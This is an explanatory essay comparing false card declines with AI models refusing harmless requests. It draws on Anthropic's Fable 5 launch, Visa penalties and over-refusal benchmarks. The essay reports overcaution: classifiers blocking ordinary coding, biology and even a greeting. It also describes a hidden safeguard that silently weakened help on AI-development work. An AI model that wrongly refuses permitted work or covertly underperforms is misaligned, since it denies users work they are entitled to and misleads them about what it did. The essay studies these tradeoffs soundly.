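Most merchants in the Datos survey already tracked false declines, and Elizabeth Graham of Entersekt, which sells authentication technology, told PYMNTS that 80% of merchants use them as a key metric. But a company can track false declines without rewarding anyone for reducing them. Between the 2022 and 2023 Datos surveys, the share of US merchants that prioritized minimizing fraud losses rose from 27% to 40%, while the share trying to balance sales against fraud fell from 25% to 9%. The two surveys didn't use identical samples, so part of the change may be chance, but there is no sign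 that tracking false declines made merchants more tolerant of fraud.

A target for reducing false declines can also backfire if they are measured badly. The usual measure counts customers who succeed on a second attempt, so a team could improve its score by making second attempts harder, which would leave customers worse off. Among merchants that track false declines, 28% in the US and 33% in the UK rely mainly on customer complaints. These usually reach customer service first, so the fraud team learns of its mistakes only if customer service passes the complaints on.

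The share of US merchants with online approval rates of at least 90% rose from 33% in 2022 to 57% in 2023, and the share at 95% or more rose from 7% to 34%. Mattei and Inhofe suggest several possible causes, including wider use of machine learning, which may have reduced false declines. They also mention growth in fraud by cardholders who never mean to pay, which the models catch less often, and a move by criminals from stolen cards to abuse of refunds and promotions. Either of the last two would raise approval rates without reducing false declines. A merchant therefore can't tell from these figures which of its measures worked, or whether any did.

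### Penalties for too much fraud

While merchants try to approve more good orders, card networks penalize them for too much fraud. A fact sheet from Visa (2025) describes its Acquirer Monitoring Program, which covers payments made without presenting the card. An acquirer is the merchant's bank. Visa calculates a monthly ratio for each acquirer and merchant:

(fraud reports + disputes) / settled payments

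The ratio is based on the number of payments, not their value. A fraudulent payment can count twice, once when the issuer reports it and again when the cardholder disputes it. On April 1, 2026, Visa lowered the limit for merchants from 2.2% to 1.5% in the US, Canada, Europe and Asia-Pacific. In those regions, the limit applies to merchants with at least 1,500 reports and disputes a month.

Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* puts the fee for a merchant over the limit at $8 per report or dispute, after a grace period for a first breach. A merchant with 1,500 of them in a month would owe $12,000. Acquirers face a stricter limit. Since January 2026, an acquirer has had to pay $4 per report or dispute if the ratio across its merchants is at least 0.5%, and $8 in some cases above 0.7%. Acquirers therefore have reason to press merchants to stay well below 1.5%.

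A merchant at its limit needs a very low refusal threshold to keep its ratio from rising. If every fraud counts twice, approving an order raises the ratio whenever the order's chance of being fraudulent is above half the limit. Cutting the limit from 2.2% to 1.5% lowered this threshold from 1.1% to 0.75%. A merchant with 100,000 payments and 1,500 reports and disputes could slightly lower its ratio by rejecting 1,000 good orders along with 8 fraudulent ones. At a 30% margin on $100 orders, the good ones would have earned it $30,000.

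Most merchants are probably far enough below the limit to ignore it. A sensible merchant closer to the limit would reject its riskiest orders first. It can also settle a dispute early through Visa's Rapid Dispute Resolution, which keeps the dispute out of the ratio, though the fraud report still counts. A merchant that is still near the limit after using these cheaper measures will have to turn away more good customers.

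Visa penalizes issuers for fraud as well. Under its 2024 rules, an issuer entered a monitoring program if fraud on its cards' online and other remote payments reached both $500,000 in a month and 1% of the value of those payments, with a separate test for disputes. Penalties began in the fourth month.

Neither the fact sheet nor the public rulebook has a comparable program for false declines. Visa does require issuers to evaluate each payment, and it forbids them to decline payments in a "systematic or wholesale manner", such as by country or type of purchase, unless there is an immediate fraud threat or another exception applies. In some circumstances, issuers also may not decline a payment solely because the card's security code is missing. These rules restrict how an issuer decides but not how often it is wrong, so a bank that scored every payment separately and wrongly declined a fifth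 of them could still comply. Visa has a reason to limit false declines because it earns a fee when a payment succeeds, and it may have private targets, since the public edition omits proprietary rules, but the published penalties all encourage caution.

The fraud limits are well justified. A software company with a 90% margin might willingly accept orders that were mostly fraudulent, but each fraudulent order leaves a cardholder with a payment to dispute and a bank with a claim to handle and perhaps a card to replace. McKenzie sees a role for regulation where firms take risks at other people's expense, and Visa's fees serve a similar purpose. An issuer's false declines also cost other people money, but Visa has no published fee for them.

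### Measuring the loss or moving it

Customer alerts, random approvals like Stripe's and targets for risk teams reduce false declines by giving the firm that made the decision better information about its mistakes. They help most when that firm already bears enough of the loss to act on the information. A merchant that loses its own sales has more reason to do so than an issuer that looks only at lost interchange.

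Liability shifts and network fees can change decisions even if nobody has counted false declines. Not all of them followed from the estimates of the 2010s. Visa introduced 3-D Secure in 2001, mainly to reduce fraud, more than a decade before Javelin estimated the cost of false declines. Most of these measures changed who paid for fraud, while merchants and cardholders still bore most of the cost of false declines. Under an approval guarantee, the decision-maker does lose money on a false decline, but only the amount of its fee.

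Visa has also tried moving part of the decision to merchants, which already bear the cost of lost sales. Under its delegated authentication program in Europe, an approved merchant can authenticate buyers itself. The issuer may not then ask for another check unless there is an immediate fraud threat, and it may not systematically decline such payments. For some of these payments, the merchant's bank accepts liability for fraud. The merchant has reason to keep the check easy, because it loses the sale if a good customer gives up. It also has reason to keep the check effective, because it can stay in the program only if its fraud rate is no higher than the rate on payments that issuers authenticate through 3-D Secure. Issuers can opt out, so the program reaches only cardholders whose banks agree to give up that part of the decision.

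## What harmful answers cost the provider, and how Claude Fable 5's threshold moved

Visa charges merchants and issuers when they have too much fraud but publishes no fee for false declines. US law on AI is similarly lopsided. A harmful answer can cost a provider money through a lawsuit, a regulator's inquiry, a mandatory incident report or an order that takes the model off the market. A wrongful refusal rarely leads to any of these.

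### Lawsuits, inquiries and incident reports

People harmed by a model's answer can sue its developer. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and agrees with it, though he finds Anthropic's safety standards inadequate overall.

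Under a reasonable-care rule, a court would ask whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. A company that had loosened a classifier a month before an attack would have to explain why, and would have an easier defense if it had blocked the whole subject instead. A user who loses an afternoon to a mistaken block has little reason to sue, because the case would cost far more than the afternoon was worth. The threat of lawsuits therefore raises *b*, the provider's share of the harm from harmful answers, but barely changes *a*, its share of the losses from wrongful refusals.

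In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive practices could in principle cover some refusals too, for example if a company advertised a model's full abilities and secretly delivered less. But the inquiry seems to have begun with safety incidents, and Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how its models are designed.

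California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. SB 53 defines these incidents by their danger, and they include harm from a catastrophic risk, a model theft that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Wrongly refused requests wouldn't meet that definition, however many there were, and New York doesn't require developers to report them either.

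Amodei's proposals for federal law would leave the same gap. His five principles all concern harm that AI might do: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and slower development of the most capable models.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it also has to tell investors about its risks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned them its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a second warning, that the company's position on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic had already faced such action in June, by its own account of what happened to Fable 5.

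### June 2026: launch, hidden safeguards and suspension

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had released an earlier model of this class only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, because the company lacked safeguards strong enough for a wider release. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Even so, it described the resulting safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal" and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

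The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Fable 5's answers). Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, and it was no longer sure that this was enough. Its example was gene therapy, in which researchers use a modified virus to carry genes into cells. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Models of Fable 5's class did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for this. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

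Another safeguard worked without notifying the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage about it from the 319-page document that accompanied the launch. Anthropic had limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models, such as designing training systems or chips. Noqta reports that this affected about 0.05% of tasks. That figure covers only this safeguard, so it can't be compared with the 5% of sessions in which the other classifiers triggered.

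Jeremy Howard, who cofounded the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a lab worried about AI improving itself should stop using its own best model for that work and let everyone else use it. Anthropic had done roughly the opposite. It had little to lose by refusing these users, because its terms already forbid people to build competing models with Claude. For this safeguard, *a* was probably close to zero, or even negative if a refusal slowed down a rival.

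By June 11 Anthropic had apologized and promised that requests flagged by this safeguard would visibly fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and that developers would get a reason for each refusal. Hiding the filter had allowed Anthropic to keep it narrow. A visible filter has to withstand more probing, so it may have to block more harmless requests. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop refusing these requests altogether.

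On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, after learning of a reported bypass. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days off the market.

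It came back with a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic accepted this even though its own review had found that the reported bypass exposed only low-risk work. The threshold formula can't explain that decision as it stands, because it assumes that an answer costs the provider something only if the request was harmful. Let c be the expected cost to the provider of an answer that merely looks like a failure of its safeguards. The provider should then refuse when:

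(p × bH) + c > (1 − p) × aB

If c is larger than aB, the provider is better off refusing even a request that it knows is harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns $20 million a day, so a 19-day suspension costs $380 million. If answering a borderline coding request had a one in a million chance of leading to another suspension, c would be $380, compared with the $4 that a wrongful refusal cost the provider in the earlier example. Even if the chance were one in 100 million, c would be $3.80, which alone would almost justify refusing. No one can measure chances this small, so a provider has to guess them, and it will probably guess higher just after a suspension.

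### The safety margin in practice

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity work that it did and didn't mean to block.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic aimed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, debugging malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block it until the company can limit access to people it trusts |
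| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging ordinary code, fixing known flaws, responding to attacks, reverse engineering malware | Allow it, though the safety margin catches some |

Much of the safety margin falls in the low-risk category. If other models can already find a software flaw, an attacker gains little from having Fable 5 find it. H is therefore small, and by the formula, Anthropic should answer almost all such requests. It blocks many of them anyway because its classifier might otherwise let through requests to find flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

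Some benign work also looks very much like prohibited work. A security analyst taking malware apart to learn how it behaves might ask why a sample crashes on a test machine. Someone writing malware could ask the same question in order to fix it. A classifier may have little in the text to distinguish the benign request from the prohibited one.

Other wrongful blocks were unrelated to the margin. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes bug reports that users filed after the launch. In one, the model refused a user who had typed only "hello!" in a session with no files or other material. In another, it refused to help edit the résumé of an application security architect. Blocking a greeting makes no one safer at any threshold, so that refusal was a malfunction. The résumé probably triggered the classifier because of its subject,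 much as the word "coke" had caused Llama 2 to refuse wrongly in 2023.

### From the August update to Fable 5.2

On August 7 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. By then it was also sending blocked biology questions to Opus 5, a newer and better model than Opus 4.8, which had received them at launch. A count of fallbacks doesn't measure this second improvement, because a question counts as one fallback whichever model it goes to.

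Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 but different cybersecurity safeguards. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers its abilities and safety tests, explains that Anthropic widened the safety margin because the model was better at hacking. In one test, Anthropic gave its models crashes from an old version of Firefox and asked them to write working attacks. With safeguards off, the new model succeeded in 98% of attempts, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 52% for Opus 5.

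Even with the wider margin, Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic had improved the classifier, and a better classifier can reduce wrongful blocks even as the company becomes more cautious about doubtful cases.

Anthropic had also changed the rules. Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in source code for any user, but Anthropic still blocks such searches in compiled programs, since attackers more often lack the source code. Users gain from this change whether or not the classifier has become more accurate. If Fable 5 had blocked a source-code search on purpose, Anthropic wouldn't have counted it as a false positive, so allowing the search in Fable 5.1 wouldn't lower the count.

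To measure wrongful blocks, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used an AI model to pick out sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers would have blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's. Using older models' traffic was a good choice because the sample can include people who had given up on Fable 5 and gone back to Opus. But an attacker's session can look defensive, and the test can't measure the losses from any of the blocks.

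Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 with the same basic division. The general model has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organizations in those fields can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

### What outside testers found

Independent testers had trouble measuring Fable 5 at launch because they couldn't always tell which model had answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares several of their results. These can also be compared with Anthropic's figure, though each tester counted something different.

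| Who measured | What they counted | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Less than 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a set of 10 general tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Anthropic published its figure on launch day, so the data must have come from people who used the model before its public release. A session can contain many requests, and one with 50 fallbacks presumably counts the same as one with a single fallback. Tests can overstate how often ordinary users are refused, because testers choose hard science questions far more often than ordinary users ask them. Anthropic's count may also include some harmful requests, so none of these figures is the over-refusal rate.

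Vals AI's results show how an average can hide large drops in one field. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The model's score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. On at least 37% of those questions, therefore, the classifier blocked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

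Anthropic's session average can hide the same kind of concentration. Suppose 4% of users are biologists or security staff who lose Fable 5 in 95% of their sessions, and everyone else loses it in 1%. If all users have the same number of sessions, the average is about 4.8%, consistent with what Anthropic reported. If customers cancel once the classifiers interrupt more than half of their sessions, the provider would lose 4% of its customers, including nearly all of its biologists and security staff, whereas it would lose none if the same interruptions were spread evenly.

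The tests also roughly show how much users lose when the weaker model takes over. On the agent tasks that Fable 5 completed without a fallback, it passed 22.8%, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. If the gap was similar on the blocked tasks, a harmless user who got Opus 4.8 instead lost about 30% of the successes they would have had with Fable 5, so f in the earlier formula is about 0.3. With the invented costs of $40 and $20,000, and a fallback that is no use to attackers, the right threshold drops from 0.2% to 0.06%. A fallback therefore justifies a good deal of extra caution, though much less than it would if Opus 4.8 were nearly as good as Fable 5.

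If a developer hasn't turned on the fallback, the GPQA Diamond score of 55.56% is closer to what users experience. The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests because it would have had to let Anthropic keep its private questions for 30 days.

### Did Anthropic overlook the cost or accept it?

Fable 5's strictness has two plausible explanations. Anthropic may have given too little weight to losses it couldn't see, as the economic account of over-refusal predicts. Or it may have known that it was refusing many harmless requests and decided that avoiding a catastrophe and releasing the model sooner justified those refusals.

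For biology, the second explanation is stronger. On launch day, before most customers had tried the model, Anthropic wrote that harmless requests would sometimes trigger the classifiers and frustrate users. It had recently faced such complaints about an earlier model, whose users reported a surge in false positives. *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, published by SC Media, describes those reports. In August, Anthropic said it had expected many wrongful blocks in biology and had accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. It noted that US intelligence agencies believe several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programs. The August statement alone could have been an attempt to present an oversight as a choice, but Anthropic had already warned of wrongful blocks at launch, before complaints about this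 model could have prompted it to.

The hidden safeguard fits the first explanation better. Anthropic had weighed narrow blocking against its users' ability to see what was happening, and it changed its mind within about two days. In that time the company had seen how angry people were, but the danger from the blocked requests had stayed the same.

Getting the model back on the market and keeping it there would have been reason enough for Anthropic to make its coding classifier stricter in July. Anthropic knew that the change would block more harmless work and announced this openly, so it hadn't overlooked the effect on users. Fear of catastrophe can't be the whole reason, because Anthropic was responding to a technique that it considered low-risk.

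Even for biology, Anthropic could have known that wrongful refusals were common without knowing how much harm they did. Its announcements give the share of sessions with a fallback and the percentage by which fallbacks fell, but not an estimate of what users lost. One critic quoted in Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. If that is right, B should include the value of delayed discoveries to people who have never used Claude. Anthropic says that biology and medicine offer AI's greatest opportunity for good, which makes the missing estimate more important.

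A record of what Anthropic expected before the launch would help separate the explanations. If staff had made a roughly accurate forecast of how many biologists the classifier would block and what they would lose, the company made an informed choice. If there was no forecast, or if the real losses were several times larger, the company accepted losses without knowing how large they would be.

The timing of later changes also helps show whether Anthropic weighed wrongful refusals against harmful answers. A provider that weighs both should move its threshold when its model becomes more dangerous or a fallback becomes more useful, and should block fewer harmless requests when its classifier improves. A provider that overlooks wrongful refusals will tend to wait for complaints or bad publicity. The wider cybersecurity margin in September fits the first pattern, since Anthropic tied it to the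 new model's hacking ability. The August update could fit either, because Anthropic had promised in June to narrow the biology filter as soon as it could, but had also heard two months of complaints by August.

That update also created a natural experiment, because it let health professionals use Fable 5 for many more clinical tasks but continued to block professional virology. Anthropic could compare the two groups' spending on Claude before and after August 7. Suppose clinicians' spending rose 30% over the next three months, while virologists' rose 5%. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the update increased clinicians' spending by about 25 percentage points. If Anthropic had expected only two or three points, it had badly underestimated how much revenue the old filter was costing it.

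Outsiders can't run this comparison because only Anthropic has the account data. The company has begun to give employee-level access to some outside organizations, including METR, which evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. They might be able to see the forecasts and spending records, but their job is to look for danger, so someone would have to ask them to look for wrongful refusals too.

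This evidence would still not show whose losses Anthropic had counted. A company could say that it had accepted wrongful refusals for the sake of safety whether it had weighed everyone's losses or only its own. An evaluator would need to know whether Anthropic's estimate included losses to patients, customers and researchers, or only its own lost revenue.

### Delaying the release instead

Anthropic has repeatedly defended Fable 5's broad filters by comparing them with a delayed launch. Waiting for a much better biology classifier would have kept the model from everyone for weeks or months. On that comparison, a biologist lost very little. Opus 4.8, which the biologist would have kept using during a delay, still answered the blocked questions after the launch, and Fable 5 was available for everything else.

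The same block looks like a much larger loss when compared with a release that had an accurate classifier, because the biologist would then have had Fable 5's answers to harmless questions as well. This is the problem Elkan warned about, since the size of a loss depends on what it is measured against. Delay is the right comparison only if Anthropic couldn't have built a better classifier by June 9. Comparing with delay can also justify almost any degree of strictness, because a model that refused 90% of harmless requests and sent them to Opus 4.8 would still be better for users than no new model.

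For the public, however, waiting has an advantage over a strict filter, because some attackers will get past any filter but they can't misuse a model they can't reach. Suppose that releasing a model would be worth $50 million a week to users, after subtracting what they lose from wrongful refusals, and that the harmful requests its classifiers miss would cause $80 million of harm a week. Releasing it would produce a net loss of $30 million a week. If six weeks of work would reduce the harm to $20 million a week, waiting would avoid $180 million of net losses, and the model would then bring a net gain of $30 million a week.

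If the harm were only $30 million a week to begin with, the same six-week wait would cost $120 million in lost benefits. A provider could also try to reduce the harm with a stricter threshold, but this would reduce the benefits too. If the classifier were poor enough, the provider might have to block so many harmless requests that no threshold would make the release worthwhile.

Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion about its next models. In August it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, *Anthropic announces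 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause had already delayed some launches.

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had separately delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, which is how well it follows people's intentions and values. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

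A pause on general release has the same effect on the public as a threshold of zero. Anthropic answers none of the requests that ordinary users would have sent to the new model, nearly all of which would have been harmless. The losses may be larger than those from Fable 5's biology filter, but they are even harder to see. A model without users has no requests to count, so the pause doesn't raise anyone's over-refusal rate, and no one receives a refusal notice or files a bug report about it.

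Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Other news could have moved the price that morning, and some investors may have been relieved that no security incident had caused the delay. But if shareholders do reward visible caution, a pause hurts the company less than it hurts users, and Anthropic would have reason to pause for longer than is best for everyone.

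Many people who worry about AI risk want Anthropic to move even more slowly. Days before the company's stock market debut, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on AI that builds more capable successors. This pressure also makes caution easier to defend than a quick release, although the critics' main concern wasn't misuse by ordinary customers.

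Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Better classifiers would let it block fewer harmless requests at any given level of risk. But Anthropic could use the same improvement to release a more dangerous model, which would need a lower threshold. Users might then have as many harmless requests refused as they do now.

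## How often AI models refuse harmless requests

Outsiders can't see a provider's refusals, but they can send its models requests they know are harmless and count how many the models refuse. This avoids one-sided feedback, because the testers decide which requests are harmless before sending them.

### How the tests work

An over-refusal test needs prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, because nearly every model answers plainly harmless ones. One example is asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes Llama 2's reply that it couldn't advise on killing any living being, including a Python process.

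Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 harmless prompts by hand. In 2024, Cui, Chiang and colleagues released OR-Bench, a much larger test of the same kind. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, and its creators tested 32 models from eight families. Llama 3 8B refused a prompt asking for help creating a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech.

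Nobody can read millions of answers, so researchers usually use another language model to judge them. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 7.1 million answers and had two judge models label each one as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The over-refusal rates from the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.99, but for unsafe answers the correlation was only 0.36. Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.11% of harmful prompts unsafely according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. Their labels differed mostly on answers that combined a warning with some help.

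Refusal rates also depend on how a test counts partial answers. In Weidener and colleagues' test of biology prompts, models clearly refused about 30% of the time, or 47% if partial and empty answers count as refusals. A researcher who gets half a protocol may be as stuck as one who gets none, but most tests would count only the second as refused.

Tests also include harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything, and testers have to score these separately from the harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) explains that only the 250 safe prompts in XSTest count toward over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas seem to have divided by all 450 prompts, since every XSTest rate they list is a multiple of 1/450. Dividing by 250 instead would raise Llama 3 8B's over-refusal rate from 4.2% to 7.6%.

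A fixed set of prompts becomes less useful over time, because developers can train on it and models improve. A Stanford database of test results now marks the test by Röttger and colleagues as saturated, meaning it no longer separates models well. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) instead generates new prompts for each test. Its software picks a topic and finds a relevant Wikipedia article, and a language model uses the article to write a harmless question in risky-sounding language. After automatic checks, the software favors the prompts on which models disagree most. Two people reviewed 200 of the harmless prompts, and both agreed with the automatic label in 99% of cases.

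### Are stricter models safer?

OR-Bench found that models that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.878 between the two rates. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both rates put the models in the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated.) This suggested that developers were accepting over-refusal in exchange for safety.

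Al Hasan and Biswas ran OR-Bench's prompts on 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and unsafe answers to harmful prompts. Over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.80% of harmless prompts and answered 0.16% of harmful ones unsafely. Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts but was no safer, answering 0.30% of harmful ones unsafely. Airavata, an Indian model, had the highest over-refusal rate but still answered 11.70% of harmful prompts unsafely.

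The two results are closer than they look. OR-Bench compared two kinds of refusal, while Al Hasan and Biswas compared refusals with unsafe answers, so a tradeoff would produce a positive correlation in OR-Bench and a negative one in their audit. Their result also depends heavily on Airavata, one of the 22 models in their full results. Without it, the correlation is about −0.38. With it, correlating the models' ranks, as OR-Bench did, gives about −0.32. Both figures suggest a modest tradeoff, though with so few models either could be due to chance.

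OR-Bench and the audit also measured safety differently. OR-Bench counted refusals of harmful prompts, while the audit also counted harmless answers to them as safe, such as answers that corrected a false premise. Unreliable labels also weaken a correlation. The judges agreed so poorly on unsafe answers that a true correlation of 0.88 might be measured as about 0.5. That is still far from zero, so labeling errors can't explain the whole difference.

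The choice of models probably matters more. Al Hasan and Biswas left out proprietary models and included several small regional ones. A poorly trained model can make both errors often, and a few such models are enough to hide a tradeoff among the rest. The passage of time explains less, because the 2026 audit includes models as old as Llama 2, and Deniz and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.836 that same year across 24 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Their method may exaggerate the link, because selecting prompts on which models disagree could favor prompts that separate strict models from lenient ones.

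The results for six of the models show the tradeoff and the exceptions to it. The older tests are a collection of fixed benchmarks.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, older tests | Harmless prompts refused, new prompts | Harmful prompts answered unsafely, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 44.5% |
| Grok 4 | 11.7% | 0.4% | 31.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | 17.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5 | 12.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
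| Qwen 3.5 27B | 20.4% | 16.1% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 32.8% | 32.2% | 0.7% |

On the new prompts, each model that refused more harmless requests also gave fewer unsafe answers, but the trade-off varied widely. Claude 4.5's over-refusal rate was about 3 percentage points higher than Gemini 3's, and its rate of unsafe answers was 38 points lower. Claude 3.5's over-refusal rate was 16 points higher than Qwen 3.5 27B's, but its rate of unsafe answers was only 0.2 points lower.

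The rates also depend on the prompts. Claude 4.5 refused more harmless requests than GPT-5 on the older tests but fewer on the new ones, so a buyer who wants the less restrictive model would choose differently depending on the tests used. Most of these companies have since released newer models, and the figures they publish are hard to compare with these test results. For example, Anthropic's session figure for Fable 5 isn't an over-refusal rate.

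In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a developer makes a model stricter, which comparisons between models can't show. They trained three small models to refuse harmful prompts and checked them along the way. Refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless lookalikes rose together. By the end, two of the models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but over-refusal on the lookalikes had passed 20%. The researchers traced this to the models processing the two kinds of prompt similarly, which means that training a model to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse the other.

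The UK's AI Security Institute has also found signs of a general tendency to refuse. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed 192 models on eight safety tests and found that three factors explained most of the differences between the models: "refusal strictness", truthfulness, and how they handled harm that depends on context.

Making a given model stricter therefore does make it safer, but a high refusal rate is weak evidence that one model is safer than another. Llama 3 8B refused harmless prompts at a rate about ten percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B, yet OR-Bench did not find it any safer. The provider of such a model could probably reduce over-refusal considerably without causing more harmful answers.

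### Training models to refuse less

Several training methods now aim to reduce refusals of harmless requests. The refusals used as examples in safety training usually begin with a stock phrase, such as an apology for being unable to help, and then give a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) removed the stock phrase and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the explanation alone. The model then answered 71% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 39%. It complied with 2% of one set of harmful prompts after either kind of training, but its compliance on another set rose from 2% to 6%.

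Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, change the training process instead. They identify the few directions in which harmful prompts push the model's parameters, and remove those directions from what the model learns from harmless prompts that resemble them. They also train the model to represent harmful and harmless prompts differently. Their method did up to 14% better on over-refusal than the next-best method, with no loss of safety. Both teams worked with fairly small open models, so the gains may be larger or smaller for providers of the largest models.

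### The price of each error in the Safety Index

Kim and Kim's result raises the question of how many additional harmful answers a large drop in over-refusal is worth. Anyone who combines the two errors into one score has to decide this. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one such score, the Safety Index, on December 1. It uses versions of OR-Bench and three other public tests, FORTRESS, CyberSecEval and Iris Safety, along with the company's own test of whether models still refuse when users try common tricks.

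The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. Refusing harmful requests gets more weight because the index covers harms such as child sexual abuse and chemical or biological weapons.

A weight of this kind is an implicit price on each error. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is a simple average with two-thirds of the weight on harmful requests:

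score = 2/3 × (share of harmful requests refused) + 1/3 × (share of harmless requests answered)

A model that refuses one percentage point fewer harmful requests can then keep its score by answering two points more of the harmless ones. The number of requests this represents depends on real traffic. If a million requests include 100 harmful ones and 10,000 harmless ones that look as risky as the test prompts, one point of the harmful requests is one request, and two points of the harmless lookalikes are 200. In that traffic, answering one harmful request therefore affects the score as much as wrongly refusing 200 harmless ones.

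At the invented cost of $40 per wrongful refusal, the two-thirds weight implies that a harmful answer costs $8,000, well below the $20,000 in the earlier examples. To match $20,000, the score would have to put five-sixths of its weight on harmful requests. But if only 10 requests in a million were harmful, the two-thirds weight would imply a cost of $80,000. The same weight can therefore be too lenient for one provider's traffic and too strict for another's.

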